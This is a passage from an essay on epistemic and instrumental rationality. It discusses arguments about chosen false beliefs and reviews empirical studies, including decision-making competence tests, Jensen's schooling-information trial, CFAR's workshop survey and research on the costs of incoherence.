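Yudkowsky gives a different argument against choosing false beliefs in *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)*, a 2007 LessWrong essay. To know whether a false belief would help you, you need an accurate picture of what will happen with and without it. To then adopt the belief, you would have to forget that picture, and forget that you had forgotten it. If you choose to stay biased without looking at the consequences, you are gambling blindly, which he calls "willful stupidity". His example is a driver who overrates her skill. She enjoys not worrying, but she also doesn't wear a seat belt, and she eventually crashes.

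The argument works against someone who wants a false belief about one particular fact. A founder who knows that her product will probably fail can't easily decide to believe the opposite. But she might know what a bias does on average without knowing the truth in each case. Suppose a course of hypnosis would raise all her credences by 0.2. By the earlier formula for the loss from an inaccurate credence, she would lose an average of 90 × 0.2² = 3.6 per decision, or 72 over 20 decisions. If her extra confidence would bring in investment worth 100, the hypnosis would be a good bet, and she could work this out without knowing whether any particular product will succeed.

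Calling this wilful stupidity seems too harsh, since she would be basing her choice on well-founded credences. Her main difficulty comes later, when she can no longer see that her credences are too high. If she then faces 40 decisions instead of 20, she will lose 144. The evidence on optimism and overconfidence also suggests that gains as large as 100 are rare.

She could do better if someone else kept track of the truth. Ulysses could safely listen to the sirens because his crew steered with wax in their ears. An optimistic founder could pitch to investors and let a more sober partner decide whether to launch. A friend could also choose what someone believes, by assuring a frightened climber that the leap is easier than it looks. The friend knows the truth and doesn't have to forget it, so Yudkowsky's argument doesn't apply. But the climber depends on his friend being well informed and on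 his side, and the climber may rely on the same false belief when choosing his next route.

Habit and natural selection can give people false beliefs that nobody chose. A woman who grew up in a cheerful family may overrate her chances without ever deciding to. If her optimism helps her, the argument against choosing self-deception gives her no reason to abandon it. However, a habit or an inherited tendency suits the circumstances that produced it. When those circumstances change, she has to look at the facts to find out whether her optimism still helps, and doing so may end it.

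In his 2014 LessWrong essay *Dark Arts of Rationality*, Nate Soares defended deliberately holding false beliefs. He recommended keeping certain useful beliefs in a separate mental compartment, while knowing outside it that they aren't strictly true. Two of his examples were "nothing is beyond my grasp" and "my willpower does not deplete". The second drew on research suggesting that people run out of willpower only if they expect to.

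If that research is right, the belief about willpower makes itself true, so Soares didn't need to deceive himself. The belief may have been roughly true anyway. A replication that Martin Hagger and colleagues published in 2016, with more than 2,000 participants across 23 laboratories, found almost no sign of willpower running out in the standard experiment. The belief that nothing is beyond his grasp is clearly false, but a true one, such as that people often give up on hard problems too early, could have had much the same effect. Soares seems to have come to a similar conclusion. A note now at the top of the essay disclaims it and adds that people can get all the benefits it describes without compromising the accuracy of their beliefs.

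### Wanting the truth for its own sake

Some people simply want to know the truth, apart from anything they can do with it. Bondy opens with Aristotle's remark that all men by nature desire understanding and Alvin Goldman's observation that people often want truth for its own sake.

A person can find out whether she is one of them by asking whether she would still want to know something that could never affect what she does. The mother of a soldier who went missing decades ago may want to know how he died, though nothing she learns will help him or change her plans. Suppose a comforting falsehood would be worth 10 to her in peace of mind, and not being deceived about her son is worth 15. Believing the falsehood would then leave her worse off by 5, so it would be instrumentally rational to refuse it, even if she would never have discovered the deception.

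Brössel and colleagues describe a grieving mother who wants to believe that her dead son was a good person, whether or not he was. Expected utility theory doesn't favour either her preference or a preference for the truth. Nobody wants the truth about everything, and hardly anybody would give up an afternoon to learn how many grains of sand are on a beach.

Stich would ask the soldier's mother why she wants a true belief instead of a TRUE* one, since only an accident of history singled out true beliefs. She can accept this and still want to know what happened to her son. She also loves the songs she grew up with because of an accident of history, and that gives her no reason to stop listening to them.

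## Do people who reason better get more of what they want?

Unlike the soldier's mother, most people who try to reason better want more than the truth. They expect to make better choices and get more of what they care about. To test this, researchers have to measure the quality of people's reasoning and how their lives turn out separately, then work out whether one causes the other.

### Tests of decision-making

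Psychologists define decision-making competence as the ability to follow the accepted principles of good choice. Andrew Parker, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and Baruch Fischhoff developed a test of it for adults, based on one that Parker and Fischhoff had used with teenagers. *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) describes the test's six parts.

| Part of the test | What earns a good score |
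|---|---|
| Framing | Judging ground beef the same way whether the label says "80% lean" or "20% fat" |
| Sunk costs | Giving up a weekend away that you'd no longer enjoy, even though you can't get the deposit back |
| Decision rules | Picking the Blu-ray player that a given rule selects |
| Confidence | Being as confident, on average, as you are accurate |
| Risk | Never rating an event as likelier in the next year than in the next five |
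| Social norms | Knowing how many people your age would excuse acts such as stealing |

In 2007 Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff gave the Adult Decision Making Competence test to 360 adults and asked which of a list of bad outcomes they had experienced, such as losing a home to foreclosure. People with higher scores tended to have avoided more of them, with a correlation of 0.29, according to UBC Sauder's reference page *Adult – Decision Making Competence*. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone in the better half on the test has about a 59% chance of being in the better half for outcomes, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation remained when the researchers allowed for age, social class and cognitive ability.

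Parker and colleagues then used a much longer study that had followed children in the United States from about the age of 11. Researchers had deliberately recruited many whose fathers had a history of drug or alcohol problems. At 19, 524 of the participants took the youth version of the test, and at 30, 214 took the adult version. For the 146 who took both, the correlation between the two scores was 0.50, or 0.33 after allowing for cognitive ability. Whatever the test measures seems to be partly stable over at least 11 years.

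Some parts of reasoning skill are more stable over time than others. Skill at applying decision rules was the most stable, with a correlation of 0.55 between ages 19 and 30. The match between confidence and accuracy, the part closest to having good credences, had a correlation of −0.03, so people who were well calibrated at 19 were no more likely than anyone else to be well calibrated at 30. The parts are also only loosely related to one another, with an average correlation of about 0.15 on the adult test. Somebody who ignores sunk costs may still be badly overconfident, so there may be no single ability that makes someone a good reasoner.

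The study also had records of the participants' behaviour and surroundings. The next table compares some of these with scores at 19.

| Measure | Age when measured | Correlation with score at 19 | After allowing for cognitive ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood | about 11 | −0.42 | −0.21 |
| Delinquency | 14 | −0.33 | −0.14 |
| Number of sexual partners | 16 | −0.29 | −0.16 |
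| Cannabis use | 19 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| Cannabis use | 22 | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| Alcohol use | 22 | +0.10 | +0.06 |

Cognitive ability accounts for much of each link. A correlation of −0.14 means the test explains about 2% of the differences in delinquency beyond what ability explains. For scores at age 30, most of the links that remained after accounting for ability were too weak to distinguish from chance, partly because fewer people took the test at that age.

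A bigger problem is that participants' mothers reported delinquency five years before the first test, so the scores can't have predicted it. Trouble at 14 might have made people worse at these tasks, for instance by keeping them out of school, or a difficult neighbourhood might have caused both. Only the drug and alcohol use at 22 came after the test, and neither was reliably linked to the scores once the researchers allowed for ability. Parker and colleagues mention a study in which children with higher scores had fewer emotional and social difficulties two years later. The scores came first in that study, but a supportive family could still explain both.

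These behaviours also may not be failures. A 19-year-old who smokes cannabis may be getting what he wants, and Parker and colleagues accept that such behaviour needn't be irrational if it follows from someone's beliefs and values. The 2007 list is better in this respect because it includes outcomes hardly anyone wants, such as losing their home.

Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak proposed a broader test in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), hoping to measure rational thinking as IQ tests measure intelligence. A broader test might measure reasoning better, but it can't show by itself that reasoning causes success, because people who differ in reasoning also differ in upbringing, money and much else. To test for causation, researchers have to change how some people think and compare them with people whose thinking they haven't tried to change.

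### Correcting a single belief

In *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling*, the economist Robert Jensen (2010) studied the effect of changing one belief, about the returns to education, among 2,250 boys at 150 schools in the Dominican Republic. The boys were in eighth grade, the last compulsory year, and had to decide whether to go on to secondary school.

Jensen first surveyed 1,500 households to find out how earnings varied with schooling. Men in their thirties who had finished only primary school earned an average of 3,180 pesos a month, and men who had finished only secondary school earned 4,479, a gap of about 1,300. The boys expected a gap of 329. About 42% of those who answered expected no gap.

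Like the man who mixed petrol with his tonic, a boy who dropped out could be choosing well given a false belief. Jensen calculated the value of lifetime earnings, discounting later income by 5% a year. Using the earnings the boys expected, leaving after primary school was worth 11% more than staying, even if secondary school had cost nothing. Using measured earnings, finishing secondary school was worth over 15% more than leaving.

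Most of the boys said they had learned about earnings mainly from people they knew. This could have misled them even if every neighbour told the truth. If people who do well after secondary school move to richer areas, the graduates who stay in a poor neighbourhood will be those who earned least. A boy there will then see little benefit from staying in school. Jensen found some support for this explanation, though he couldn't rule out others.

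At a randomly chosen half of the schools, the interviewer ended by telling each boy what men with different amounts of schooling really earned. A few months later, the boys who had heard the figures expected an earnings gap of 765 pesos, compared with 418 for the others. They still underestimated it, but by much less. Over the next four years they completed about 0.20 more years of school on average than the others.

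The average hides a large difference between richer and poorer boys. Jensen compared boys from households above and below the median income.

| Effect of hearing the figures | Poorer half | Less poor half |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gap in monthly earnings | +344 pesos | +386 pesos |
| Years of school completed | +0.04 | +0.33 |
| Share who finished secondary school | −1 point | +5 points |

Knowing which option is best helps people little if they can't take it. The poorer boys changed their beliefs almost as much as the others, but their behavior hardly changed. Jensen's main explanation is that their families couldn't afford to keep them in school and couldn't borrow against the boys' future earnings.

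Another possible explanation is that the poorer boys started with a lower estimate of the gap (231 pesos, compared with 417), so the same increase may have brought fewer of them to the point where staying in school seemed worthwhile. Similarly, raising the founder's credence from 0.2 to 0.4 wouldn't change her decision. Jensen thinks this explanation is less likely, because estimates of the gap seemed to predict schooling less well among poorer boys in general. He also warns that he hadn't designed the experiment to compare the two groups, and only the difference in years of schooling was statistically reliable.

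The trial is good evidence that correcting a belief can change an important decision. It is less certain that the boys ended up better off, because Jensen measured their schooling but not their later earnings. If each extra year brought the average gain of about 325 pesos a month, the extra 0.33 years would add about 107 pesos a month. But boys who stayed in school because of the interview may gain less than the average, and wages could fall as more people finish school. The information was still cheap to provide. J-PAL's *Impact of Information on the Returns to Education*, a summary by a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports 0.23 extra years of education for every $100 spent.

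Other trials have had mixed results. Jensen describes one by Trang Nguyen in Madagascar, where children attended school more and did better in tests in the months after their parents learned what schooling was worth. In a Kenyan trial by Pascaline Dupas, teenage girls took fewer sexual risks after learning how common HIV was in different age groups. They could use this information at once because they now knew which partners were the most dangerous.

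In rural China, however, Prashant Loyalka and colleagues (2013) found that telling students about the returns to schooling had no significant effect. Their trial covered 131 schools and more than 12,000 students. A second group received career counselling, and more of them dropped out. Loyalka and colleagues suggested that the counselling had shown students how hard it would be to get into an academic high school, at a time when wages for unskilled work were rising. If so, dropping out may have been the right choice for some of them. Better beliefs may help people even when they don't make the choice researchers hoped for.

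### Training people to reason

The boys in Jensen's trial learned a fact and didn't have to become better at thinking. Courses in reasoning, by contrast, aim to help with decisions nobody has researched in advance. Parker and colleagues mention a study of American high schools in which history lessons built around decision-making improved students' decision-making competence. But the link between scores on such tests and later life is uncertain, so a higher score doesn't establish that a student's life will go better.

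The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation with close ties to LessWrong, runs four-day workshops that teach techniques for thinking, planning and handling emotions. It tried to measure the workshops' effects on people's lives. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* compared participants' survey answers from shortly before a workshop with their answers about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second.

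| Measure | Change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Planning projects and getting them done | +0.45 |
| Feeling that emotions help more than they hinder | +0.41 |
| Satisfaction with work or study | +0.36 |
| Happiness | +0.19 |
| Satisfaction with life as a whole | +0.17 |
| Income | +0.05 |
| Hours worked | −0.10 |

All but the last two changes were statistically significant. Participants also reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before.

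The survey showed no clear sign that the workshop had made participants less biased. One question described Jack looking at Anne while Anne looked at George. Jack is married, George isn't, and we don't know whether Anne is. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop, 34% of those asked got this right, and afterwards 43% of a different group did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For three other biases, including overconfidence, the survey was too small to detect any bias even before the workshop, so it had little chance of detecting an improvement.

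The study had no control group, because CFAR didn't want to find willing participants and then keep them away for a year. Keys therefore considered whether the participants, whose average age was 27, would have improved anyway. Happiness doesn't usually rise during people's twenties, and conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year, compared with the 0.24 that Keys found. Keys also considered whether people who gained nothing had been less likely to answer the second survey. Those who answered late presumably had most in common with those who never answered, and Keys used their answers to estimate that the missing people had inflated the results only slightly.

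People may sign up when their lives are going badly and then recover, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. Keys asked CFAR's staff whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point. Five replied, and on average they thought people arrived at a very slightly high point, but all stressed that they were guessing.

Nearly all the measures were also self-reported. Among the questions about projects, the biggest improvement was in thinking ahead about obstacles, which the workshop had specifically recommended, so some people may have learned only that this was the right answer. A small randomised trial that CFAR ran in 2012 found gains in emotional stability and in people's belief that they could handle problems. Keys points out that with so few people and so many measures, some positive results were likely by chance.

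Taken at face value, the survey suggests that the workshops made people somewhat happier and better organised, but it gives no reason to think that more accurate beliefs were responsible. A person who starts planning her projects and finishing them becomes more instrumentally rational, even if she remains as overconfident as before.

### Does incoherence cost anything?

Many tests of reasoning check whether people's answers are consistent with one another, as decision theory requires. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) asks whether people lose anything when their answers are inconsistent.

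They first looked at 107 articles that mentioned money pumps or similar arguments alongside transitivity, and found no demonstration of anyone being repeatedly exploited because of intransitive preferences.

They also looked at preference reversals, in which people rank two options differently depending on how they are asked. In the standard example, a safe bet has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1, while a long shot has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

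A trader could exploit this. If a woman prefers the safe bet but prices it at $3 and the long shot at $5, the trader can sell her the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $3. She has lost $2 and has no bet. Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on this topic, but only four had tested whether people lost money this way. In one, people reversed their preferences 33% of the time at first and less than 5% of the time after nine rounds of trading. In another, a group went from 55 reversals to one after three trades.

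Searches on other kinds of incoherence turned up even less, apart from a few negotiation exercises in which the wording of an offer affected students' course grades. Arkes and colleagues then wrote to a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers, asking for cases where incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one was worth examining further. In it, people placed hypothetical bets that broke a rule of probability, and an earlier study had found the same with real money. Neither study had tested whether people would keep making the mistake once a trader exploited it.

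Arkes and colleagues note that a lack of evidence of harm isn't evidence that there is none, since hardly anyone has looked. The trading experiments arguably support the other side, because the participants were losing money through their reversals, which is presumably why they stopped. The experiments show that people can learn to avoid such losses when the losses are quick and obvious and the same choice keeps coming up. But a boy decides only once whether to leave school, and the losses from choosing wrongly are slow and hard to see.

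The searches also concentrated on losses from which someone else profits. But an agent loses out whenever she ends up with an outcome she likes less than one she could have had, even if nobody profits from her mistake. Suppose the founder launches when she hears that 60% of similar products succeed, but cancels when she hears that 40% of them fail. If she is equally likely to hear either description, she gives up a launch worth +28 half the time, for an average loss of 14 per decision. No trader is involved, and she may never notice the loss. To measure such losses, researchers would have to know what people want and what they would have got by choosing differently, which is much harder than counting inconsistent answers.

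One of the ten suggestions was Parker and Fischhoff's original study of teenagers. Arkes and colleagues set it aside because it linked low scores to risky behaviour in general, rather than a particular inconsistency to a loss in the same area of life. This is fair if we want to know what harm an inconsistency does. But it means their review excludes the best evidence, weak as it is, for a connection between coherence and people's lives.

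They also argue that incoherence can be sensible. In an example they adapt from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. Adding another apple seems to reverse his preference between an apple and nothing. But if outcomes include everything he cares about, taking the last apple and taking one of two are different outcomes, and his choices are coherent. The example is a good objection to checking people's choices for consistency without knowing what they care about.

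In an experiment with over 800 people, those who violated expected utility theory and chose inconsistently over time earned more on average than those who didn't. This held when the researchers accounted for people's attitudes to risk. But earnings may be the wrong measure, because someone who consistently prefers a smaller payment now to a larger one later will earn less and still get what she wants.

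Their strongest point is that coherent beliefs can be badly wrong. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV doesn't cause AIDS and 1% sure that it does is coherent. Someone who is 99.9% sure that it does and 1% sure that it doesn't is incoherent, because the two add up to more than 100%, but is far closer to the truth. South Africa's government acted on a belief like the first one and delayed treatment, and by one estimate about 330,000 people died as a result.

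Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) compared coherence with accuracy. They asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about a blood test for prostate cancer. Some questions were related, so the researchers could check whether each person's answers were consistent with one another as well as with the medical evidence. According to Arkes and colleagues, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

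This result supports accuracy over coherence as a standard for beliefs, but it doesn't show that accurate beliefs led to better outcomes. Berg and colleagues also found that men's beliefs about the pros and cons of the test didn't explain whether they had taken it, perhaps because they did what their doctors suggested. If the men's beliefs played no part in the decision, their accuracy couldn't have improved it.

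*Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* (Gigerenzer, 2019) gives a reason why coherence might matter less outside the laboratory. Leonard Savage meant his axioms for "small worlds", such as a lottery, where the agent knows every possible state and consequence. The founder of a new company doesn't know all of these, so even if her credences about sales and costs are perfectly coherent, she can go bankrupt because of something she never considered.

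### The rationalists' own doubts

People on LessWrong, where the slogan about winning became popular, have argued for years about whether studying rationality helps anyone win. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander raised the question early, in his 2009 essay *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great*. He distinguished the ordinary good sense of an intelligent, scientifically literate person from the extra techniques taught on the site. He thought the techniques had given him greater clarity of mind, but he found little sign that they made people more successful, which he attributed partly to weakness of will.

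The limited data fit this fairly well. Much of the link between decision-making competence and behaviour disappears when researchers control for intelligence, and CFAR's participants reported more progress with planning and motivation than with biases. But none of these studies compared experts in the site's techniques with equally intelligent people who had never heard of them, so Alexander's claim about the additional techniques remains mostly untested.

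A later LessWrong essay, *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, defends the study of rationality by making a more modest claim for it. It defines rationality as finding ways of thinking that lead to better beliefs and decisions, which is only one route to success. People often do better by copying their neighbours and working hard. Learning to tell good advice from bad can take years, and the benefits may not make up for the time spent. If the time the founder spends training would otherwise have been worth 50 to her, and training improves each decision by 2 on average, she needs to make more than 25 decisions for a net gain.

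The essay also warns against using general success as feedback, because a person or a course would learn from it slowly, just as the investor took a long time to prove his skill. People who set out only to win may come to treat accurate beliefs as optional. The first to do so might know when they can do without accuracy, but newcomers who never learned to reason carefully could not tell whether they were winning.

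The essay argues that careful reasoning helps where information is scarce and common wisdom isn't good enough. A founder, for example, has to do better than competitors who have all read the same advice. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, there was no scientific consensus to copy. According to the essay, rationalists handled those first months well, but many of them then stayed in stressful lockdowns longer than they should have.

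One commenter objected that deciding whom to copy, and when, is itself a large part of being rational. The author accepts this and had included the skill in the definition, but replies that having a skill is different from profiting from the effort to acquire it. Both seem right. The objection concerns what makes a choice rational, and the essay mostly concerns how people should spend their time. Neither settled the argument, and in July 2025 somebody posted an essay on the site under the title *Why is LW not about winning?*

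The Dominican boys are a useful test of the advice to copy what works. They relied on the people around them, and this led many of them to underestimate what school was worth. A very careful boy might have wondered whether the graduates he knew were typical, but he couldn't have worked out how far off his estimate was by reasoning alone. Jensen had to survey 1,500 households to find that out, and a boy who knew nothing about selection effects could use the answer as soon as he heard it.
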